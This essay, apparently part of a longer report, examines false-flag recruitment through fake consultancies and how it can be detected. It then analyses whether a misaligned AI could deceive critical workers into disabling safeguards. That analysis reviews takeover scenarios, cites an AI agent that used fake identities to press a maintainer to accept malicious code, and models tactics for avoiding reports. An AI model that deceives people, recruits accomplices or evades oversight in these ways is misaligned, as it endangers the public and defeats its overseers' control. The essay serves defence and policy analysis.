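An applicant who can't rely on the recruiter's answers has to check them using something the recruiter doesn't control, such as a telephone number she found herself or a bank's records. These checks often show that a story is false but seldom reveal whom the recruiter really serves, though she doesn't need to know that to refuse.

### What the target can check

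The applicant can start by contacting the supposed sender through a number or address not taken from the message. Daniel DePetris exposed the false Jenny Town this way, more or less by accident, when he sent the real one his follow-up questions. The check works only when the recruiter is impersonating a real person or organization. Any number the applicant finds for an invented consultancy will probably come from its own website, and the recruiter will answer the call. Proof from the recruiter is worth even less, since the callers who claimed to be from the FSB sent photographs of forged identity cards to people who doubted them.

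She can also ask who the client is. Honest firms often keep that confidential, so a refusal proves little. A name is more useful, because she can call the client and ask whether it commissioned the work, though the answer may still mislead her if the client is itself a front. The Government of Canada advises applicants to demand more information about the employer, and to suspect a firm that cannot supply basic details and has little online presence. ClearanceJobs, a job board for clearance holders, suggests looking for evidence of real clients and for independent news coverage, which a new front would find hard to arrange. It also recommends finding work through its own site, which is self-interested advice.

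Meeting a recruiter in person shows that he exists, but little else. The Army officer met Dickson Yeo several times without learning that Yeo worked for Beijing. Alexander Csergo grew suspicious because the cafés where he met Ken and Evelyn were oddly empty, but he could not tell from the meetings whom they served. At a meeting abroad, the supposed clients may even be intelligence officers. A meeting is a much better check against an AI, because the AI would have to send somebody, and the applicant could ask that person who had hired him.

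### Which warning signs survive AI?

Some of the warning signs on official lists are mistakes that recruiters happen to make, and others are things they can hardly avoid. AI removes many of the mistakes. The signs below come from the Canadian guidance.

| Published warning sign | Does AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| Spelling and grammatical mistakes | Yes |
| A young face with a senior job title | Yes, because an operator can generate a face of any age |
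| A photograph that a reverse image search finds elsewhere | Yes, if the face is newly generated |
| A generic job description, or broken links on the website | Mostly |
| A company with little history | Partly, because AI can write old-looking articles but cannot easily create independent records |
| No physical address | No, because a front can claim an address but somebody can visit it |
| Payment from an account with no clear connection to the company | No, unless the front opens a real company account |
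| Higher pay for non-public information | No |

An unnamed client is a lasting warning sign because the recruiter is hiding the principal. A request for non-public information is the most lasting sign, since a recruiter who never made one would get only public information. But the request usually comes late, after the recruit has delivered a trial report and taken some money.

The FBI's case offers some evidence that people notice the durable signs. Investigators identified the sites through people who came forward, according to *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026). Dan Wierzbicki, who runs counterintelligence at the FBI's Washington field office, said some of them had found it "kind of weird" to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online system. They noticed this despite the AI-generated photographs. But Wierzbicki did not say how many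 recruits found the payments odd and kept quiet.

Relying on the older signs could now do harm. An applicant who has learned to look for bad English may feel reassured when she finds none.

How much a sign should worry a former official also depends on how often honest firms show it. Suppose 1,000 firms offer consultancy work to former officials, and 20 of them are fronts. If 18 of the fronts and 294 of the 980 honest firms refuse to name the client, only about 6 per cent of the firms that refuse are fronts (18 out of 312). If 12 of the fronts and 10 of the honest firms pay from a stranger's account, 55 per cent of those that do are fronts (12 out of 22). These figures are invented, but real ones would probably follow the same pattern, because commercial confidentiality is common and a consultancy has little reason to pay through a stranger.

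### What an employer can check

Many government employers require staff to get approval for paid outside work. This rule is well suited to countering false flags because it applies no matter who the client is. Rules about foreign contacts are easier to evade. American clearance holders must report contact with anyone they know or suspect to be from a foreign intelligence service, but a recruit who believes in the consultancy has nothing to report. Retired American military officers need permission to work for a foreign government, but one who thinks he is writing for an investor won't ask for it.

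An approval rule also requires a second person to consider the offer, someone who is neither flattered by it nor short of money. The rule fails if the recruit conceals the work, as the State Department employee who wrote for Yeo apparently did.

A suspicious offer is worth reporting even without proof. A message from an unknown consultancy may seem only slightly odd to one engineer, but a security office that hears about the same consultancy from six engineers in a month knows much more than any of them and can warn the rest. The Five Eyes bulletin accordingly advises people to report to their employer's security office first.

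These checks weaken when someone leaves government. ClearanceJobs reminds readers that they must still protect secrets afterwards, but a laid-off analyst usually has no manager to approve her next job and may not know whom to call. FDD says serving officials probably receive briefings about fake consultancies, and recommends that the US government also reach out to former and retired staff. That seems sensible, since the fronts advertise for those people.

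### Do awareness campaigns work?

Britain's "Think Before You Link" campaign began in the civil service in April 2021. Security and behavioural specialists at the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then part of MI5, designed it, and it reached over 450,000 civil servants within weeks, according to CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021). It asks them to recognise suspicious profiles, report them to a security manager and remove them from their contacts. City Security Magazine's *Think before you link* reports that the centre's research found strong parallels between approaches from such profiles and romance scams. If so, a friend may notice the problem before the target does.

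The American equivalent is a film, *The Nevernight Connection*, about a recruiter who uses a false online profile to find a former intelligence official. The FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center released it in 2020 to raise awareness, according to *Intelligence Threats & Social Media Deception*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies.

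Neither government appears to have published evidence that its campaign changed people's behaviour. Britain leaves much of the measuring to employers. The NPSA, which succeeded the centre that designed the British campaign, suggests that they use a five-minute staff survey and data on security breaches. The survey asks which materials employees saw, what message they took from them and how their behaviour changed. Individual departments may therefore have unpublished results. A survey is a weak test, though, because people who have just seen a poster know which answer their employer wants.

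Counting reported approaches doesn't settle the matter either. MI5 knew of more than 10,000 approaches over five years, according to Civil Service World's article on the campaign, *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts*. MI5 later gave a figure of more than 20,000, but it covered only Chinese spies, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Even if they were, the increase could mean that spies were writing to more people or that the campaign had taught more people to report them. A better test would be to send some staff an invented job offer before and after a campaign, and count how many replied and how many reported it.

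### What platforms and payment companies can see

A job site can detect things an applicant cannot, such as one operator running several recruiters' profiles. City Security Magazine reports that LinkedIn removed almost 38 million fake profiles in six months. Most were presumably spam or ordinary fraud, so the number doesn't show how many spies the site caught.

LinkedIn also lets users verify their identity with an official document, or their workplace with, for example, a work email address. Identity checks make it harder for operators to invent staff, but they would not have hindered Yeo, who recruited under his own name. A work email address shows only that a person can use the company's email, as anyone running a front company can. A verified company page has the same weakness if the platform checks only that the company exists and that the person managing the page belongs to it.

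A recruit sees a stranger's name on a transfer, but the payment company may also see which bank card funded it, in which country, and whom else the account has paid. If an account sends $1,500 to each of nine retired officials, the company could notice a suspicious pattern that no single recruit could. Identity checks on accounts can fail, as they apparently did with the 13 seized sites, but when they work they record a real person's name. That person may only have lent the account, but investigators can at least ask who wanted it.

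### What a company register can prove

Britain has recently made it harder to list fictitious people on its company register. Since 18 November 2025, directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the government agency that keeps the register, before their company can be formed. People usually do this with a passport or driving licence, though some can answer security questions instead (Companies House, 2025). The rule also covers "persons with significant control", who must verify their identity within 14 days. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) describes these as people who own or control a company, for example by holding more than 25 per cent of its shares or having the power to appoint its directors.

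After a year, around 90 per cent of live companies had complied with the identity checks, which had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The Insolvency Service brought its first prosecutions under the scheme in September 2026, according to its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Companies House also plans to mark on the public register where people have missed the deadline, which would be easy for applicants to check. The requirements for limited partnerships, and for directors that are themselves companies, were left for a later stage.

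These checks are a real obstacle to a front whose directors don't exist, and so to an AI, which has no passport. But they show who runs a company, while an applicant wants to know whom it works for, and no register of owners and directors lists a company's customers. Imagine a woman in Leeds who owns all the shares in a small consultancy, has verified her identity and files honest accounts. Her only customer is a man in another country who says he represents a trade association but secretly works for a military intelligence service. Everything in the register is true, and the woman herself may not know whom she is serving.

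A website may also claim a registration that isn't its own. The Singapore company with nearly the same name as Aspirify Consulting was facing removal from the register in May 2026, according to News Made Clear. An applicant who searched for the name would have found a real company but would not have learned who ran the website.

The United States, by contrast, has dropped most of its ownership reporting. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021 to combat anonymous shell companies, required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. FinCEN also announced that it will delete information Americans have already reported. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business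 in the United States may still have to report, and only about owners who are not American, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

The exemption makes little difference to a job applicant, because the public could never search FinCEN's database. It matters more to investigators, who must now find out who owns an American consultancy in some other way, such as from its bank. Morrison Foerster explains that banks must still identify a company's owners when it opens an account, although since February 2026 they have had to repeat the check less often.

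### How long does a seizure last?

When the FBI seized the 13 domains in June 2026, it replaced the sites with notices telling visitors what had happened, according to the Justice Department. A recruit who had believed one of the firms was real would still find the FBI's warning, but only if they went back to the site.

Operators can start again after their sites are seized. On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department seized more than 30 domains linked to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated Western news sites. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacements, most of them online within 24 hours. The replacements kept the old names and changed only the endings, to ones such as ".cc" and ".so". Some were registered seconds apart, and the sites went on publishing at about the same rate.

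A fake consultancy would lose more by changing its name than a fake newspaper would, because it would have to explain the new name to people already writing for it. Finding new recruits under that name would be easier, since nobody expects to have heard of a small consultancy. AI would not make rebuilding much faster than the Russians managed in 2024, but it could make the new sites harder to connect with the old ones. DFRLab linked the Doppelganger sites partly through shared Google Analytics accounts, which track visitors, and through links to images on the seized domains. Researchers also look for copied text. An AI could easily write fresh text for every site, but the operators would still have to avoid reusing accounts and servers.

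Early removal may therefore achieve more than a seizure two years later. FDD wants the government to share what it knows with job platforms so they can take down a suspicious profile before many people see it.

### Laws that make AI disclose itself

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems designed to talk directly to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The EU had just postponed many of the Act's other rules, but it deferred only a few of the duties in Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026).

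One such duty is to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Money Brief's *sample recommendation* (2026), an anonymous page. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the stricter rules for AI in employment, which the Act treats as high-risk, now start on 2 December 2027. An AI that interviews applicants must therefore already identify itself, but employers who use one have another year before the stricter rules apply.

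Article 50 is meant to prevent deception, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*. But it is unlikely to deter a recruiter who is already lying about his client and possibly stealing identities. Intelligence services may not be breaking the Act at all, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A misaligned AI cannot pay a fine itself, though the company that provided it can.

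The law can still hinder a deceiver. Most people who want an AI recruiter will use a commercial product, and if its provider has built in the disclosure, a deceiver has to remove it or find another system. Marked images could help a job site spot invented staff, at least when the operator used a compliant image generator and left the mark in place. A false denial of being an AI may also be easier to prove than espionage.

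Once people are used to AI systems that identify themselves as AI, they may wrongly assume that anyone who doesn't is human. Article 50 also doesn't require the AI to reveal who its client is, which matters more to a recruit than whether it is an AI.

### One offer taken through the checks

In this invented example, Helen Marsh retired five months ago as a naval logistics planner. Marta Lind, who says she is research director of Halden Reach Advisory in London, offers her $1,500 to write eight pages on delays at Pacific ports. Lind says the client is an investor in shipping. In one version, a hired intermediary runs the firm for a foreign intelligence service, while in the other an AI agent runs it alone.

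In both versions, Marta's messages are fluent and her photograph is new, so Helen learns nothing from them. She rings the number on the firm's website. In the version with a human intermediary, a woman he has arranged to take the call answers. In the other, the AI answers in a slightly artificial voice and, if it follows a rule like Anthropic's, admits what it is when Helen asks. That tells her Marta is software but not whom Marta serves, because honest firms use AI recruiters too. If the operator had stolen a real researcher's name, Helen could have exposed either front the same afternoon by writing to that researcher.

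Helen asks who the investor is, and both versions of Marta politely decline to say. Then she searches the company register. The intermediary has paid a man with a valid passport to be the director, so Helen finds a real company with a verified director and is wrongly reassured. The AI has found nobody to act as director and there is no such company, which would be enough to make a careful person stop.

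Suppose Helen assumes the firm is registered abroad and asks to meet Marta. In the human version, the woman from the phone call takes Helen to lunch and talks knowledgeably about ports. In the AI version, the AI first suggests another call, then hires a freelancer to go in Marta's place. He knows nothing about ports, and when Helen presses him, he admits he has never met anyone from the firm.

If Helen has explained all this away and written the report, the payment comes from the account of a man she has never heard of. This happens in both versions, and it is the kind of thing that led people to go to the FBI. Helen calls her old department's security office, where two former colleagues have already reported the same offer. The call would have worked just as well on the first day. It exposes both fronts because each had to write to many people to find one who would agree.

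If Helen says nothing to anyone, Marta asks in her next message which supply ships are in refit and what Helen's former colleagues expect to happen to the ships. An investor in ports might want to know that, but Helen has no right to tell him, whoever he is, so she can refuse without first verifying anything about Marta.

Investigators would then try to trace the payments and the bills for the website. In the human version, they may reach the intermediary, who might sincerely say he works for a trade association. In the AI version, they find the freelancer and the man who lent his account, and both say Marta Lind hired them. To get further, they would need records from the company whose servers the AI ran on.

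## Could a misaligned AI recruit critical workers this way?

A misaligned AI might want something far more dangerous from a critical worker than the eight pages about ports that Marta Lind wanted from Helen. A critical worker is someone whose job lets them disable a safeguard that many people depend on, such as an engineer at a power station, a technician at a data centre, or a programmer who approves changes to widely used software. Writers on AI takeover disagree about whether an AI could win such people over, and most mention human helpers only in passing.

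### The argument that it could

In his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky explains why an AI would want human helpers. He now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He sets aside why AI systems might turn against people and considers what would happen if they did. He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do from a computer, without assuming superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He supposes that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

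People could switch off those copies' servers, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run without interference. They might win human allies by deception, by threats, or by sincerely promising to treat them well once AI was in charge. The copies would give their allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. The authorities would find this hard to detect because everything would officially belong to people. It might look like a group of investors renting computers for trading. Karnofsky calls all this speculative.

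Most of what the AI in Karnofsky's scenario would need from these allies is lawful. Someone who leased a warehouse for a supposed trading firm would have no moral qualms to overcome, and Karnofsky notes that an AI might even rent servers without an ally by posing as a customer. His argument is therefore stronger for this kind of help than for sabotage. He discusses critical workers mainly as targets of threats, which he thinks might win over political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

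Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to The Spectator, they write that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer. According to SuperSummary, Sable befriends isolated people, bribes researchers, passes for a remote freelancer with AI-generated video in interviews, and has a human intermediary put robots in a remote barn. A deadly virus then emerges from an institute where a researcher says he was trying to cure diseases, at his AI's suggestion. If he is telling the truth, he was wrong about the purpose of his work, like the geographer who thought he was surveying bridges for relief convoys.

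Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations and predict only the ending. They compare superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which will certainly win even though nobody can foresee its moves. Their argument is hard to test against evidence about recruitment, because an AI that failed to recruit anyone might still win some other way.

Newer scenarios rely less on recruiting people. In *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, Morgan S (2026) suggests that an AI could pick the best targets out of eight billion people and message only a few of them. Some risk of detection would remain, which Morgan S considers hard to quantify.

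The Spectator describes an experiment from 2002 in which Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. A person played the AI and had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper, who knew the AI was supposed to be dangerous, to release it. At least two gatekeepers agreed. But this was a game with no real danger, and two successes are weak evidence unless we know how many gatekeepers refused.

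A real incident provides better evidence. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had tried to put malicious code into an open-source project, where outsiders can propose changes and a maintainer decides which to accept. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. Apparently nobody had told it to deceive people. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents powered by both companies' models took unauthorised actions in the evaluation.

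This comes closer to false-flag recruitment than anything Luna or Mona did. The agent used invented people to try to get a harmful act from someone with the power to perform it. But it was working on a hacking test, so the incident doesn't show that it had long-term aims of its own. It also asked for something the maintainer could do from a desk in seconds.

### The argument that people and institutions would stop it

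Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how fast people and organisations can change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They reject the view that a superintelligence would easily overcome such limits. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as a separate species.

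They are writing about how society adopts AI, so applying their argument to a hostile recruiter takes an extra step. A power station's access rules, shift supervisors and procedures for unusual work slow down saboteurs as well as innovators. However, a recruiter can use a false flag to get around obstacles like these. If a rule requires an engineer's approval, the recruiter can get it by deceiving the engineer, without breaking the rule.

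Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Recruiting an engineer is also open-ended and might take months. But a recruiter can write to many people and may need only one to accept, whereas a paper has to satisfy experts looking for faults.

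Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, addresses human accomplices more directly. As a company commander in the US military, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because it is generally offline and operated by people. An AI that wanted to seize power by force would have to take over weapons that armies had made dependent on AI, build its own, or get leaders to order their forces to stand down. Building weapons might require persuading enough people to make them, and a stand-down would work only if the forces obeyed. Steckler grants that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all.

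In an illustration with invented numbers, a plan has five steps and the AI has an even chance at each, so the whole plan works about 3 per cent of the time. If the AI has 20 such plans, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one works is about 47 per cent. Steckler emphasises the number of steps, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely on there being many possible plans. Real plans would probably share some steps, such as staying undetected, and an AI that failed at a shared step would fail at every plan that included it.

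Steckler's argument is about military conquest, but an AI wouldn't have to defeat an army to black out a city. He also considers poorly controlled AI a large-scale threat even without a takeover.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for cyberattacks by an AI called Sable, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague. Kraus finds this implausible, because the public would probably have seen alarming uses of AI long before a superintelligence existed. Developers could also use cheap language models to check a more capable AI's emails and social media posts for signs of malice.

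Events have partly supported Kraus. After the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026, an investigator who finds a strange operation online is more likely to suspect an AI. But those incidents happened during tests, which people ran and could review afterwards. A power station's security office that received one odd message would have much less evidence.

### How does an AI compare with an intelligence service?

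The KGB needed a general to play its exiled baron and years to train a go-between in North Africa, but an AI could make up cover stories with far less effort. It could claim to represent a club of exiled officers to one person, a safety charity to another and an insurer to a third, then drop the stories that failed.

It could also reread its notes before every message, which in principle would let it keep thousands of stories consistent. Agents in the AI Village failed to do this even with a word puzzle, though newer systems may do better. Shared servers or payment accounts could expose the stories even if they were consistent.

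An intelligence service can keep its own files secret, but an AI that runs on someone else's computers may leave a record there of everything it writes. OpenAI learned Visionary Advisory Group's purpose because the operators had described it to ChatGPT. An AI would have to escape this kind of scrutiny before it could plan freely. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

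A state can have a real institution back up a recruiter's cover story. Kevin Mallory's contact claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, which could have confirmed this if the Chinese government had wanted it to. An AI can use the academy's name, but it can't get staff there to vouch for it unless it deceives them too.

Intelligence officers with diplomatic immunity usually risk expulsion rather than prison. People who work for an AI can be imprisoned, even though the AI itself can't. The freelancer who attends a meeting as Marta Lind has no immunity and no reason to protect an employer they have never met.

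Yeo's handlers met him only in China, where American police could not arrest them. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be the safe headquarters Karnofsky describes. His argument is somewhat circular, because the AI would need human allies to get a headquarters and would have to recruit the first of them without one. Rented servers in a country that does not cooperate with foreign police might be safe enough for the AI to start recruiting.

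An AI also can't meet a recruit in person, and anyone it sends instead might report it. But a recruiter doesn't always need to meet a recruit. Yeo never met the security specialist he cultivated for years. Promises of refuge may be a bigger problem. Stewart Nozette and Nathan Laatsch both wanted citizenship of the country they thought they were helping, which an AI posing as a government could promise but not provide.

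An intelligence service caught recruiting suffers some embarrassment and continues operating, but an AI caught recruiting might lose everything if its developer shut it down. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a real superintelligence would not let people know there was a problem until it was too late to solve it. Every stranger it approached might expose it, so an AI that careful would have a strong reason to recruit very few people, or none if robots and ordinary commercial services could do the work.

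The comparison is weakest on the task itself. Recruiters used most of the fronts in the public record to get information. A retired official can write a report at home without deciding to hurt anyone, and if the report is bad, the recruiter loses only the fee. An engineer who disables a safeguard has to do it at work, where colleagues may notice or alarms may go off, and she knows what the safeguard is for. She may also need help, because important sites seldom depend on one safeguard or one person.

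Lying about whom the recruiter serves doesn't solve any of these problems. An engineer who would refuse to endanger a city for Moscow would also refuse to do it for a Dutch banker. The recruiter would have to lie about the act too, perhaps by calling it an authorised test, but the engineer's employer has procedures for such tests, and she would expect to see the paperwork.

Some critical work is closer to writing a report. The open-source maintainer could have approved the code without leaving home. A data-centre employee only has to describe the site's security to a supposed researcher, and an AI might use the answers to break in electronically. Sourbut notes that people are often still the most vulnerable points in computer systems.

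### One hundred approaches

Suppose an AI approaches 100 critical workers. Each has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating, a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach and a 94 per cent chance of ignoring it. These numbers are invented, because the known cases don't show the real rates.

Each worker has a 99 per cent chance of not cooperating, so the chance that none of the 100 cooperates is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. That gives the AI about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. But someone will almost certainly report it. On average five workers will, and the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The chance that the AI finds a helper and nobody reports it is only about 0.4 per cent.

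The AI could do much better by approaching people one at a time and stopping as soon as someone agreed. Reporting is five times as likely as agreeing, so the AI would have about a 17 per cent chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it. This supports Morgan S's idea of messaging only a few people, but approaching them one at a time would be slow, because the AI would have to wait for each person's reaction before trying the next.

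Reports help only if somebody acts on them. Suppose the AI approaches all 100 people, but only one report in ten leads to any action. Each approach then has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to action, and the AI's chance of getting through all 100 without any rises from 0.6 to about 61 per cent. Its chance of doing so and also finding a helper rises from 0.4 to about 39 per cent. If nobody acts on any report, that chance is 63 per cent.

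Requiring two people to act together also makes recruitment much harder, especially if the AI can't choose which two. If two particular people must both cooperate and each has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is 1 in 10,000, and approaching 98 others doesn't improve it.

| Who must cooperate | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 100 | 63% |
| Any two of the 100 | 26% |
| Both operators at any one of 50 sites with two operators each | 0.5% |
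| Two particular people | 0.01% |

If only one in ten of those who agree carries out the act, the chance of at least one success falls from 63 to about 10 per cent.

All these calculations assume that people respond independently of one another, but the workers may read the same warnings and receive similar messages. Suppose the AI's story has a one in ten chance of being excellent, and that 10 per cent of people cooperate if it is and nobody does if it isn't. On average 1 per cent still cooperate, but the chance of at least one helper falls from 63 to about 10 per cent.

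The same applies to reports. Suppose that half the time the story alarms nobody, and the other half 10 per cent of people report it. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that nobody reports it rises from 0.6 to about 50 per cent. Assuming independence therefore overstates both the AI's chance of finding a helper and the defenders' chance of hearing about it. An AI could make the responses more independent by writing a different story for each person, but this would raise both its chance of finding a helper and the chance of a report.

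Colleagues' decisions are not independent either. Korbein Schultz drew in a fellow soldier, and a recruited operator might draw in a colleague. If the first of two particular operators has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, and then a 20 per cent chance of bringing in the second, the chance that both cooperate is 0.2 per cent, 20 times the figure in the table.

### Where the two sides disagree

People disagree about whether deceived recruits will carry out harmful acts themselves. Some clearly will, since pensioners in Russia set fire to banks for callers who claimed to be from the FSB. But arson needs no special access, and the pensioners had no colleagues who would recognise a false order. The technician who helped hide something in the American consulate in North Africa is a better comparison for critical workers, because he had a trusted position. However, his recruiter really belonged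 to the local service that he feared. An AI could claim the same authority, but it would have to prevent the worker from checking.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would connect the reports. Kraus expects society to notice trouble and respond. Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. The case of the 13 seized websites supports both views. People came forward and the FBI connected their reports, but the seizures came two and a half years after the operators began creating the sites. That may be soon enough to stop a consultancy that buys one essay after another, but not an engineer who acts within a week.

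An AI that used a different front for every target would make the reports harder to connect. In the example, five security offices might each hear about a different firm and treat it as an isolated case. To connect the reports, they would have to share what the recruiters had asked for as well as the firms' names. Such sharing would work even if developers failed to control their systems, so it would fit the kind of resilience that Kapoor and colleagues call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

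The sides differ most over how many people an AI would need. In Karnofsky's account, an AI could start with a few allies who rent servers, while in Steckler's it would need enough people to build an arsenal, or leaders whose troops would obey an order to stand down. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, partly through an AI workforce loyal only to the group's leaders. If software can replace soldiers and officials for human plotters, it could presumably do so for an AI. Steckler expects that kind of change to be slow, at least in the armed forces, and points out that the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

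At the rates in the example, an AI that needs only one recruit would have to send perhaps 100 messages and would still need some luck. If it needs 50 recruits, it would have to approach about 5,000 people, and about 250 of them would report it.
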